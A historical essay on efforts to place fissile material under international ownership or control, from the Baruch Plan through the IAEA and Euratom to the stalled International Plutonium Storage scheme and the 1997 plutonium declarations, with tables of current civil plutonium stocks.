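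The Soviet shifts are harder to interpret. Shils thought that Stalin's government was confused and had not grasped the importance of the bomb. The cables are evidence against at least the second claim, because Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely and Stalin was already building a bomb. Holloway warns that this attention does not show that they wanted an agreement or thought one possible. He thinks it made sense for them to criticise the American plan while offering a reasoned alternative, to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. This explanation fits the concession of November 1946 well but the brief acceptance of management less well, and most of the cables predate that acceptance.

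### The Soviet bomb programme

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. If he was determined to finish it, no version of the plan could have succeeded. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Delay also suited a government that was still building its bomb. American estimates of how long Stalin would need ranged from 5 to 25 years, but his scientists tested a bomb just over three years after the commission first met.

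Gromyko's testimony is the best single piece of evidence on Soviet intentions, but he was recalling events from decades earlier, and a negotiator whose talks failed may prefer to think they were hopeless. He said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons, which suggests that Stalin's decision depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do. The ongoing Soviet bomb programme does not rule out a bargain either, since a state can build something partly to trade it away, and the United States was also making bombs throughout the talks. Holloway describes no document in which Stalin considers what he would accept in exchange for stopping.

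### American sincerity and domestic politics

There is good reason to doubt how much the United States wanted a compromise. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Groves thought the Soviets were one or two decades away from a bomb. The US tested atomic weapons at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was meeting. According to the Department of Energy, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall scheme. Zaidi and Dafoe go further, concluding that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda.

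Domestic politics made the American position more rigid. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Before the Senate confirmed him, Baruch had to promise that the government would enter no agreement without the consent of Congress. When Wallace publicly attacked the veto clause in September, Truman dismissed him from the cabinet, and any later retreat on the clause would have looked humiliating. Shils thought that as hopes of agreement faded, the clause became useful mainly for embarrassing the Soviets in front of the Western public.

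However, a cable of 20 November 1946 suggests that Washington had not closed every private channel. In it, Dekanozov (1946), the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told Stalin that the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, wanted to see him about atomic control and had said that Truman attached great importance to it. Smith might have said this whatever Truman intended. Shils believed that the White House and State Department had sincerely favoured control at first, but suspected that they might have withdrawn once they saw what it involved for the United States.

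American politics can explain Baruch's inflexibility and the veto clause. It explains less well why the Soviets objected to international ownership and management, provisions that came from the consultants' original design.

### The Cold War and the case for "overdetermined" failure

A staged plan works only if each side believes the other will go on to the next stage. By the spring of 1946 that belief was already weak. The United States and the Soviet Union had quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the exposure of a Soviet spy ring had added to the mistrust. The bomb was another source of it. But both sides had taken their main positions on the plan by July 1946, before relations deteriorated further with the Truman Doctrine and the Marshall Plan in 1947 and the Berlin blockade in 1948. The general breakdown in relations therefore better explains why the two sides never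 resolved their disagreement over the plan than why they disagreed in the first place.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes and removing one obstacle would not have saved the plan. They think better-informed and more orderly policymaking would probably have changed nothing. Success would have required a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors were more accommodating, the two powers were equally armed, or their leaders were far more afraid of an arms race.

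Older accounts give more weight to the choices both governments made. Wu accepts that the Soviets may have joined the negotiations only for propaganda, but she criticises American policymakers for designing an effective system without asking what Moscow could accept. Shils holds both governments responsible because nobody can know what the untried concessions would have achieved. He and Wu wrote without access to Soviet archives, and the evidence that has emerged since favours the more pessimistic view that Stalin would have refused every offer. But that view depends on historical work on the Soviet side, which Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge is comparatively scarce.

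Their verdict is convincing for the plans the two governments put forward. The order of steps and the question of foreign managers were each probably enough to prevent agreement, but the veto was not. The evidence does not settle the much stronger claim that every possible plan was certain to fail.

### Could the original version have succeeded?

Baruch's changes to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report are an obvious possible reason the plan was never adopted. Those who think the original had a chance can point out that, without the veto clause, Gromyko would have lost his easiest objection. The report would also have placed a share of the Authority's plants and stockpiles on Soviet soil, a valuable offer to a country that had no bomb. Acheson believed that the Russians would reject a system based mainly on inspection, which was an argument for the ownership scheme. The amendment of February 1947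 shows that Soviet diplomats could at least propose international management in writing. The US embassy in Moscow assessed the report in April 1946, before Baruch altered it. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946) did not rule out reluctant Soviet acceptance of a moderate solution if compelling national interests required it.

The same telegram is also strong evidence for the opposite answer. Smith could not see what those interests might be. He expected Moscow to hold out for full technical data and the freedom to use it without supervision. He wrote that the Soviets knew American democracy would not let Washington use the bomb to force them into an agreement, and that they were probably confident of building their own. The Soviet press had not mentioned the report.

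The original was in one respect even harder for Moscow to accept than Baruch's version, because it left no mines in national hands. It also did not address the Soviet complaint about the order of steps. Wu quotes one historian's view that the consultants were in effect asking for a revolution in Soviet society. In return, the Soviets would have gained a part in atomic development, though they knew they could build weapons themselves within three or four years.

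The original plan did not mention enforcement, so it would also have had trouble with senators who wanted guarantees before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union probably would not have accepted it, and American ratification was far from certain. Leaving out the veto clause would still have been worthwhile, because the clause had little military value and without it Moscow would have had to argue about ownership and inspection instead.

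## What did the IAEA and Euratom come to own in the 1950s?

The IAEA came to own almost nothing. Its 1956 Statute allowed it to store fissile material that members contributed and supply it to reactors elsewhere, but governments kept their material and traded it directly. Euratom, the atomic energy community that six Western European states founded in 1957, became the legal owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in their civil programmes. It left the material with the companies and laboratories that used it, which could treat it almost as their own.

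### Eisenhower's bank

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in the speech that gave the American "Atoms for Peace" programme its name. Governments with nuclear programmes would contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to what diplomats called a bank or a pool. The agency would store and protect the material and find ways to allocate it to peaceful uses such as generating electricity.

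Eisenhower's proposal asked much less of governments than the Baruch Plan had. No state would have to give up its mines or plants, and Eisenhower said the work could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that a worldwide inspection system would cause. The agency would only need to measure the material it received, but a state could go on producing more than it gave away.

The purpose was still disarmament. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the deposits were supposed to reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither country could deliver a knock-out blow. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the agency for decades, calls this part of the plan a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had decided to shrink their arsenals. Instead, between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads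 to 18,700 and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

The Soviet Union at first dismissed the proposal and insisted that governments renounce nuclear weapons first, much as Gromyko had in 1946. Foreign Minister Molotov also complained that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted this, and Gerard Smith, an American diplomat, had to explain to him that Molotov had been better informed. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread, Smith and his colleagues could answer only that "ways could be found".

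Soviet reluctance changed the American design. If only the United States and perhaps Britain made deposits, the bank would reduce only one side's stocks. In November 1954 the American delegate Henry Cabot Lodge therefore told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a "clearing house", which would match requests for material with suppliers and hold nothing itself. In July 1955 the Soviet Union joined the negotiations and offered some uranium, and the Americans partly returned to the idea of a bank. Twelve states finished a draft of the Statute in April 1956, and a conference of 82 states approved it that October. It took effect in July 1957.

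### What the Statute allows

The IAEA's Statute allows both models. Article III authorises the agency to act as an intermediary between members, to provide materials itself, and to acquire plants and equipment where existing ones are inadequate. The agency must control the use of any fissile material it receives, so that the material serves only peaceful purposes.

Article IX sets the rules for the bank, which cover "special fissionable material", meaning plutonium-239, enriched uranium of any grade and uranium-233, an isotope made from thorium. Members may offer as much of it as they think advisable, on terms they agree with the agency. A donor can keep the material at home or, if the agency consents, place it in an agency depot. The agency can tell the donor to deliver some of it to another member without delay, but can demand for itself only what it needs for its own operations and research.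 Donors cannot reserve their material for a particular project. They can change the amount on offer at any time if the Board of Governors approves.

The Statute therefore allowed for the bank but did not require anyone to put material in it. A government could pledge uranium, keep it in its own vault and still comply with Article IX.

The agency has no right to refuse fissile material, because the negotiators wanted it to draw stocks away from weapons. It can decline natural uranium and thorium because, as Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) explain in *Atoms for Peace*, it might otherwise have been "overwhelmed" with materials in surplus supply. Both had advised the American negotiators, so their explanation suggests that even before the agency opened, its designers did not expect all nuclear materials to stay scarce.

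The Statute does not settle who would hold title to material supplied to the agency. A donor might sell or lease it, and Bechhoefer and Stein thought the legal form relatively unimportant as long as safeguards applied. The consultants of 1946 had made ownership the centre of their scheme, but ten years later American advisers were content to leave it to individual contracts.

Article IX requires the agency to guard the fissile material it stores against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and to avoid large concentrations in any one country or region, but nobody had worked out how. Fischer reports that the expectation that the agency would store material counted in favour of Vienna as its seat, since Austria was neutral and lay between the two blocs. Bechhoefer and Stein thought Vienna unsuitable for storage and suggested an island, where the staff could dump the material into the sea if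 someone tried to seize it.

### The power to demand deposits

Under Article XII.A.5 the agency can also require deposits of fissile material that a state recovers from used fuel, in practice mostly plutonium.

Suppose a country obtains a reactor through an IAEA project, reprocesses the used fuel and recovers 100 kg of plutonium. It may keep what it needs for research and for reactors it already has or is building, under continuing safeguards. If that comes to 30 kg, the agency can require it to deposit the other 70 kg. If the country later starts building a reactor that needs 40 kg, the agency must promptly return that amount on request.

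This release rule favoured the depositor. The agency could refuse to release plutonium for a use it had not approved, but the clause gave it no right to refuse a proper request because relations had worsened or the government looked less trustworthy. A state could also reduce the amount it had to deposit by building more reactors that used plutonium. Bechhoefer and Stein did not expect this to matter soon, because few reactors of the time could use plutonium, so most of it would have to be deposited.

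The clause also applies only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which the parties ask the agency for safeguards, so a state does not accept it just by joining the IAEA. At India's insistence, it applies only as far as it is relevant to the project or arrangement. The first attempt to use the clause, as the basis for a plutonium storage scheme, began in 1976.

### India's objections

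The twelve-state draft gave the agency an almost unrestricted right to dispose of the plutonium that assisted countries produced. India led the opposition, and safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who headed the Indian delegation, argued that the draft would let the members of the Board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate the countries that received help.

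India made several other arguments:

- Safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own deposits, which would never need to ask the agency for any.
- If safeguards followed the material through each later generation, a country that had accepted help once would never be free of them.
- A state with a weapons programme should receive no help at all, because fuel for its civil reactors would free its own material for bombs.

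Several developing countries compared the safeguards to colonialism. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, also opposed safeguards on natural uranium. The United States replied that without controls on by-product plutonium, countries could accumulate far more than they needed for peaceful uses.

The complaint about unequal treatment was accurate. Bechhoefer and Stein thought the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada would probably never ask the agency for assistance, so the countries with the most fissile material would not be subject to the rules they were writing for others. The argument about freeing material for bombs was also sound, but the conference did not act on it.

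But India had an interest in staying free of controls. It planned to run a reactor called CIRUS on natural uranium, and that reactor later made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974. Stieff Research and Development points out that the facilities behind the test were outside IAEA safeguards, although India had placed other facilities under safeguards.

The French and Swiss delegations devised the compromise, which let states keep the plutonium they could use and reclaim the rest when they needed it. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards. The agreement removed the last obstacle to a unanimous vote, but the agency lost its discretion over the plutonium. That discretion had been the part of the draft closest to the 1946 plans.

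### Pledges and deliveries

At the end of the conference the United States offered the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, contained in uranium that observers assumed would mostly be low-enriched. It also promised to match whatever other countries contributed before July 1960. The Soviet Union had pledged 50 kg, in low-enriched form, and Britain pledged 20 kg. Matching those two pledges would have added only 70 kg to the American offer.

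The American offer came to about 67 of the IAEA's present significant quantities for low-enriched uranium, and the Soviet offer to less than one. The Soviet offer was too small to have affected the Soviet arsenal. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Sri Lanka offered natural uranium or thorium.

In May 1959 the agency signed agreements with the three nuclear powers on the terms for drawing on the nuclear material they had pledged. According to the IAEA, the powers' representatives used the ceremony to emphasise the agency's major function as a supplier of nuclear materials. Hardly any supplies followed, and Fischer writes that, apart from some minute exceptions, none of the pledged material ever reached Vienna. The agency built no depot for it, recruited no guards and never drew up the scale of charges the Statute called for.

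The agency did arrange some transfers between members. In 1968 it supplied American enriched uranium for part of the fuel of a Pakistani power reactor. Mexico and Yugoslavia also obtained power reactors and fuel through it. Fischer thought this was probably because they did not want to be seen buying from a superpower. The goods usually went straight from the manufacturer to the customer, and the agency's part was a formality. It did not own a substantial stock of fuel until it set up the reserve in Kazakhstan, some sixty years after its founding.

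### Why the stock never formed

The most direct cause was competition between the United States and the agency it had created. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed the US government to share nuclear technology, and by the end of 1959 it had cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Many members of Congress preferred these agreements because they could decide who received American uranium and keep it from the Soviet Union's allies, whereas an international agency would have had to consider requests from any member. The Soviet Union also offered agreements, and had them with 26 countries by 1968. Buyers had little reason to object, since dealing directly with a supplier was quicker, simpler and no more expensive.

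Sterling Cole, the agency's first Director General and a former Republican congressman, openly criticised his own country for this and demanded a change of policy, but did not get one.

There was also less demand than Eisenhower had expected. He had told the General Assembly that nuclear electricity was already available, but it did not become a practical option until the 1960s. Natural uranium was no longer scarce either. The IAEA opened with few customers, and they had a growing number of other suppliers, which made a bank of nuclear material less useful.

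These reasons explain why the agency did not become an important supplier, but not why it failed to draw material away from weapons. That would have required large deposits whether or not any reactor needed the fuel. The Soviet pledge is better evidence for why this did not happen. The Soviet Union still had little fissile material and would not give up a significant share of it while it was far behind in the arms race. The United States could spare more, but it was also building thousands of warheads. A better supply system at the agency would not have changed either government's military plans.

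### How the agency became an inspector

The bilateral deals that left the bank without customers later gave the IAEA its main job, inspection. Most of the American agreements provided that the agency would eventually take over the inspections, and in the 1960s requests for it to do so became the usual way its safeguards began.

The agency's safeguards started slowly. It first applied them in 1959, to three tons of natural uranium that Canada had supplied to Japan. In 1961 the Board approved a rudimentary system for research reactors, despite resistance from the Soviet Union and several developing countries. The Soviet Union changed its policy in 1963, as both superpowers became more worried about other countries getting the bomb.

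In 1956 Thailand, evidently prompted by the United States, proposed an amendment allowing the agency to inspect any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked. Few people took it seriously. Some delegates thought it naive because no sensible government would ask to be inspected, and the drafting committee did not bother to add a way to recover the costs. The amendment went into Article III of the agency's statute and later became a legal basis for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

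### Euratom's title

Western Europe went further toward common ownership. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted to pool their nuclear industries, and France in particular wanted to be sure that West Germany would not build a bomb. In January 1956 a committee led by Jean Monnet, a French advocate of European unity, proposed a community that would be the sole owner of all fissile material and use it only for peaceful purposes. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, supported the proposal, arguing that "whoever owns the fuel" would be able to make nuclear weapons.

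In *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, Ozga (2001) traces the idea partly to the Baruch Plan and partly to American law. The founders hoped strict control would persuade the United States to sell them reactors and enriched uranium.

The negotiating governments weakened the plan. France decided to keep the option of building a bomb and would accept only a four-year pause in making one, during which its weapons research could continue. It also wanted Euratom's inspectors in other countries but not in its own. West Germany objected to common ownership and to a monopoly on buying fuel, and proposed that Euratom have "custody" of fissile material instead of title. In November 1956, West Germany accepted the monopoly, with exceptions for shortages and for abuse by Euratom.

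The treaty of March 1957 produced almost the reverse of the German proposal, because Euratom received title and the users kept custody. Articles 86 to 91 set out the arrangement:

- The Community owns all special fissile material that anyone in a member state produces or imports, provided it is subject to Euratom's safeguards (Article 86).
- Whoever has properly acquired the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health (Article 87).
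- Euratom's Supply Agency keeps accounts of the material in the Community's name, and any gain or loss in its value goes to the holder (Articles 88 and 89).
- The Council of Ministers can adjust the system if circumstances change, and national law governs the ownership of everything else, including natural uranium (Articles 90 and 91).

When a French utility imports enriched uranium today, the Community comes to own the uranium. The utility still pays for it, stores it and burns it, and bears the loss if the price falls. The Community also owns the plutonium that forms in the reactor, which the utility has the same right to use as the uranium.

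The Community does not own weapons material. Its title extends only to safeguarded material, and Article 84 excludes from safeguards any material that a state is processing for defence or has stored in a military establishment. France tested its first bomb in 1960, two years after the treaty took effect.

Ozga judges that Euratom came closer than the IAEA to what the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed. That is true of its legal form, but the treaty contains nothing like the report's "red light", because it allows a government to own and run a plant that makes fissile material and to use the product in bombs.

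Euratom's main strength is its inspections. It regulates operators directly instead of negotiating with their governments, and it can enforce its rules through the European Court of Justice. It can also take over an offending company's management temporarily or withdraw its nuclear material. The power to withdraw material does not depend on ownership, since it also covers natural uranium, which the Community does not own.

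In 1958 the United States accepted Euratom's inspections in place of the IAEA's, which kept the agency out of one of the most promising markets for nuclear power. Cole complained that the United States divided countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

### Does the title constrain anyone today?

Articles 86 to 91 remain in the treaty, but they restrict users very little. The Supply Agency has more influence. Article 52 gives it the first option to buy nuclear materials produced in the Community and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice, utilities have long negotiated their own deals and sent them to the Agency for signature.

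The Agency can withhold that signature. In the 1990s it refused to let a German utility, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, fill an order with cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, to limit Europe's dependence on one region. The European courts upheld the decision. The order was for natural uranium, so the Agency relied on its power over contracts rather than ownership. The European Commission's plan of May 2025 for ending Russian energy imports proposed restricting new contracts for Russian uranium that need the Agency's signature.

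The title's one notable legal effect has been to help give the Community a place in a treaty negotiation, which left users' rights unchanged. In 1978 Belgium asked the European Court of Justice whether member states could join a planned convention on protecting nuclear material from theft without the Community. In Ruling 1/78 the Court decided that the Community had to take part in matters within its own powers. Its reasons included the Community's ownership of fissile material and its powers over supply and safeguards.

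Britain's departure from Euratom showed that legal title to nuclear material makes little practical difference. Britain had joined in 1973 and held the world's largest stock of separated civil plutonium. Under its Withdrawal Agreement with the European Union, Euratom's ownership of special fissile material in Britain ended with the transition period on 31 December 2020. Title generally passed to whoever already had the right to use the material, and the plutonium stayed where it was.

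## Why did International Plutonium Storage stall?

International Plutonium Storage was a plan for the IAEA to make states deposit surplus plutonium with it, a power it had held since its founding but never used. Experts from member states worked on the plan from December 1978 to November 1982. They settled most of the mechanics but could not agree on whether the agency could refuse to return plutonium, and ended with three rival versions of the plan. By then, the reactors that were supposed to need the plutonium looked much further off. Fifteen years later, nine governments agreed to publish figures on their plutonium stocks but kept the stocks under national control.

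### The expected surplus

India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, which Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking any agreement, which Canada disputed. According to Fischer, every other member of the IAEA's Board of Governors who spoke about the test expressed concern, but nobody proposed condemning it.

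Oil had just become much more expensive, and governments expected nuclear power to spread quickly. Planners expected uranium to run short, so reprocessing used fuel and burning the plutonium looked attractive. They had the highest hopes for the fast-breeder reactor, which can convert uranium-238 into more plutonium than it consumes but needs a large load of plutonium to start. France and West Germany were reportedly about to sell reprocessing and enrichment technology to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials in particular feared a "plutonium economy", in which many countries would separate, ship and store a bomb material as an ordinary fuel.

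Safeguards were not designed to prevent stockpiling. The IAEA's *International Plutonium Management* explained in 1977 that they do not stop a state from separating plutonium or limit how much it may keep, so a government could report every gram honestly and still build up a large stock. Theft was also a worry. *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage* (Kupp, 1983) described plutonium in a bottle, tank or canister as an easy target for diversion and a concern in case of terrorist attack.

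In June 1976 the IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, asked a small group of his staff to identify what international management of plutonium would involve. The agency thought the surplus of separated plutonium would probably grow steadily for the rest of the century. The study tentatively concluded that it might be time to use the agency's power to require deposits, and that the system should treat all countries alike and control releases for domestic use as well as for export. Controlling domestic use was the bolder idea, because a state would need the agency's approval to put its own plutonium into its own reactors. The staff thought the agency could bear the cost of a store but would probably not build one from its own budget.

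A parallel IAEA study looked at regional centres where several countries would share reprocessing and storage, but none was built. According to Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, the study estimated that such centres would cut the cost of the main services to between a half and a third for many countries with small programmes. The study also warned that the host country might obstruct the others.

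The United States wanted to go further and discourage civil plutonium altogether. President Jimmy Carter launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation in October 1977, hoping to persuade other countries to treat used fuel as waste. The sixty-six countries that took part declined to call any fuel cycle more dangerous than another, but they favoured international storage. The evaluation's summary, reprinted in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), points out that separated plutonium already existed and that some countries had definite plans to make more, so storage would be useful whatever the rest decided.

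### How the stores would have worked

The expert group designed storage as an extension of safeguards, using the reports and inspections that states already accepted. In its original concept there were five steps:

1. **Registration.** The state reports all its safeguarded separated plutonium, including any it owns abroad.
2. **Statement of use.** If it wants to use some of the plutonium straight away, it declares the purpose and the quantity, and can then send that plutonium directly to a fuel plant.
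3. **Deposit.** The rest counts as "excess" and goes into an international store, apart from a limited quantity that the state may keep.
4. **Return.** The state can reclaim plutonium by submitting another statement of use.
5. **Verification.** Inspectors check that the state uses the plutonium as declared, until it goes into a reactor.

The experts proposed designating stores at the reprocessing and fuel plants where plutonium would be anyway, rather than having the IAEA build its own. They thought building new stores was impracticable and needlessly expensive, and they wanted to move plutonium as little as possible because shipments were costly to guard. The IAEA would supervise everything that went in or out, under an agreement with the state responsible for the site.

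This made custody cheap but weak, because the plutonium would remain within reach of the host government's soldiers. It also fitted poorly with the Statute's rule against storing too much in one region, since the agency's staff expected production to be concentrated in Western Europe until about 1990 or later. Spreading the material more widely would have required countries willing to store other countries' plutonium, but in March 1982 a British energy minister told Parliament that the government did not envisage storing any plutonium except what came from reprocessing in the United Kingdom (Hansard, 1982).

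### The three alternatives

For three years the group developed this single concept, which became Alternative A. Then, in early 1982, some developing countries proposed a looser scheme, Alternative B, according to *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983). Three other countries responded with Alternative C, which was stricter than the original. In *International Plutonium Storage* (1983), Turrentine, writing from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, says the participants behind Alternative B "broke ranks". The group forwarded all three versions without recommending any.

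| | Alternative A (the original) | Alternative B (developing countries) | Alternative C (three other countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the state register? | All its safeguarded separated plutonium | Only what it declares to be excess | All its separated plutonium for peaceful purposes |
| What is "excess"? | Whatever no statement of use covers | Whatever the owner decides it does not need | Whatever no statement of use covers |
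| What may stay outside the store? | A limited quantity | A limited quantity, related to each plant that handles plutonium | A limited quantity, under special seal |
| When does the agency return plutonium? | Promptly, if satisfied that the use is peaceful and safeguarded and will not lead to stockpiling | Promptly, on request | Promptly, once it has assessed the same points in advance and also that the use is non-explosive |
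| Who sets the limits on stocks at fuel plants? | The plant operator and the agency | The owner state, which notifies the agency | As in A, with review by an advisory body of participating states |
| How does the agency check the use? | It compares the actual use with the declared one | Through ordinary safeguards only | As in A, and it also reviews scrap awaiting recovery |
| When does the plutonium leave the register? | Usually when it enters a reactor | When the agency returns it | When safeguards on it end |

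Two changes in Alternative C were more significant than they look. It dropped the words that limited registration to safeguarded plutonium, so registration could have covered uninspected civil stocks in nuclear-weapon states. It also explicitly ruled out explosive uses. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had already given these up, but a country outside the treaty might have argued, as India had in 1974, that an explosion could be peaceful.

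Both sides could find support in the Statute. It entitled the agency to require deposits, which Alternative B would have made voluntary. It also provided for the prompt return of deposits, and owners could object that the long assessment Alternative C required beforehand would prevent this.

### A request for 500 kg

Suppose a state has 2,000 kg of plutonium in an international store beside its reprocessing plant. It asks for 500 kg, about 62 significant quantities, to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. The delivery would raise its fuel plant's stock from 200 kg to 700 kg, above the plant's buffer limit of 600 kg, which is the most it may keep on hand to run smoothly.

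Under Alternative A, the state submits a statement of use, and the agency must be satisfied that the plutonium will not pile up. The state can pass this test by promising to respect the buffer limit, taking 400 kg now and the other 100 kg after the plant has shipped 100 kg as fuel. It can also pass by showing that the delivery would not push the plant's stock above the inventory stated in its design information. If that inventory is 1,000 kg, the state can have all 500 kg at once. Inspectors then follow the plutonium until it is in a reactor.

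Alternative B makes the request almost a formality. The state sets the buffer limit, so it has probably chosen one high enough not to constrain it. The state gives the amount, form, date and destination, and the agency returns the plutonium and removes it from the store's inventory. Ordinary safeguards continue. If 300 kg is still unused at the plant two years later, the state has to consider, in consultation with the agency, whether to do something about it.

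Under Alternative C, no plutonium moves until the agency has assessed the statement of use. The agency might ask why the state needs 500 kg this year if its reactor will not be ready for another three years, and it holds the request until the state answers. If the agency and the state still disagree, the Director General can ask the advisory body for advice. The plutonium remains registered even after it has been through the reactor.

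Under all three alternatives, the government could send soldiers to take the plutonium from the store. Under Alternative B, however, it could get the same 500 kg legally by asking, and other governments would have no clear reason for alarm. Under Alternative C, removing plutonium without approval would be an obvious breach, much like the "red light" of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and other countries would then have perhaps one to three weeks to respond. Seizure would give the same warning under Alternative A, but a state with a plausible fuel programme could obtain large amounts without breaking any rule.

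### Why the experts could not agree

Berkhout identifies three sticking points: the meaning of "excess", the conditions for release and the location of the stores. The main argument was over whether the IAEA could withhold plutonium if it was not satisfied that the owner would use it peacefully.

"Excess" was hard to define because it depended on a government's plans. A government that intended to build several breeder reactors could say it needed nearly all its plutonium, and inspectors can measure a stock much more easily than they can judge an energy policy. Alternatives A and C tried to tie the word to specific uses and quantities. Alternative B let the owner decide what was excess, which avoided the argument but also let a state keep whatever plutonium it liked out of the store.

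Owners also had a recent reason to want a guarantee that they would get their plutonium back. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the US to renegotiate almost all its existing nuclear agreements. The fuel cycle evaluation recorded that certain major suppliers had applied new conditions to existing contracts, or announced that they would, and that long negotiations might delay deliveries. Customers complained that this was unfair to countries that had kept their promises. A state that had just been through such a dispute over imported uranium could reasonably fear another over its own plutonium.

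The experts had agreed that an acceptable plan should promote non-proliferation and the use of plutonium as fuel, treat states equally and not interfere with national energy programmes. These aims conflict as soon as the agency refuses a state's request. The plan also could not treat all states equally, because it did not cover the military plutonium of the nuclear-weapon states. Fischer similarly argues that American policy at the time could hardly avoid discriminating while those states still needed plutonium for warheads.

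Depositors would have given up some control over their plutonium and received little in exchange beyond the right to ask for it back. According to Berkhout, governments generally thought that safeguards and their own guards were enough, and that international control would not improve their security enough to justify the loss of sovereignty. In 1983, Turrentine was still asking how to make storage attractive to the countries that held plutonium. A guaranteed supply of fuel might have helped, but the IAEA's separate committee on supply assurances, which met from 1980 to 1987, also ended without agreement.

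Meanwhile the problem began to seem less urgent. New reactor orders fell in much of the industrialised world, the expected uranium shortage did not arrive, and breeder reactors did not enter early commercial use. British and French companies signed large reprocessing contracts in 1978 and 1979, so other countries could send their used fuel abroad and had less need for their own plants. The spread of reprocessing that had alarmed people in 1974 slowed without any storage scheme.

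This helps explain why governments did not take up the open questions after 1982. It explains the split itself less well, because the experts were arguing about the agency's rights over plutonium and some of their governments still considered the matter urgent. The IAEA's 2005 review says that the storage plan and similar initiatives failed mainly because countries could not agree on the non-proliferation commitments that participants should make.

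The decline of the breeder reactor also removed the main expected use for separated plutonium while reprocessing continued, so more of the material became surplus. There were fewer countries to worry about than the planners of the 1970s had feared, but the stocks that a storage scheme was meant to hold kept growing.

### The declarations of 1997

Nine countries began informal talks in Vienna in 1992. Japan was the main sponsor because it worried that its growing plutonium stock would make other countries suspicious of its intentions. Plutonium from weapons dismantled after the Cold War had added to the problem.

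The talks produced guidelines for managing plutonium, which the governments adopted in late 1997. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (INFCIRC/549) lists them as Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. They report their civil stocks each year, and the IAEA circulates the reports. Berkhout, writing just before the guidelines took effect, described further provisions on exports and on avoiding an undue increase in the number of storage sites. The exporting and importing governments must both be satisfied with the intended use, the amount and the timetable before any plutonium moves.

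This arrangement kept the idea of a declared use but applied it only to trade between countries, and governments themselves judged those uses. No state had to deposit anything. The United States had wanted more, including reports on highly enriched uranium and a timetable for reducing civil plutonium. European countries and Russia opposed the uranium reports, arguing that the material was a traded commodity and that the figures were confidential. The other participants rejected the timetable because they expected their stocks to stay large.

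### Who holds civil plutonium now?

*2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), a summary by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, puts declared civilian plutonium at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. The total equals about 47,000 significant quantities.

| Owner | Plutonium declared as civil, end of 2024 | Details |
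|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 t | No change over the year; also stores 24.1 t for other countries |
| France | 99.25 t | Up 3 t; also stores 14.45 t for other countries |
| Russia | 66.1 t | Up 1.2 t |
| United States | 49.4 t | Mostly surplus military material, much of it probably still in weapon parts |
| Japan | 44.4 t | 8.6 t in Japan, 21.7 t in Britain, 14.1 t in France |
| China | Unknown | Last reported 40.9 kg, for the end of 2016 |

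In 1997 Berkhout estimated that the world had a surplus of about 150 tonnes of separated civil plutonium. The declared total has more than doubled since then, even excluding the American military surplus, and publishing the figures has not stopped the growth.

Only about 146 of the 379 tonnes are under IAEA or Euratom safeguards, so declared material is not necessarily inspected. The rest is covered by various undertakings not to use it for military purposes. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) counts France's civil stock and all the plutonium of countries without nuclear weapons as safeguarded, but none of Britain's own, which Euratom inspected until Britain left. India, which never joined the guidelines, has an estimated 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, of which 0.4 tonnes are under IAEA safeguards.

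Reporting is voluntary, and some governments have skipped years or stopped altogether. The United States did not submit a report for 2023. By March 2026, China had filed nothing for 2017 to 2024, so the declarations no longer show whether it is building up a civil plutonium stock.

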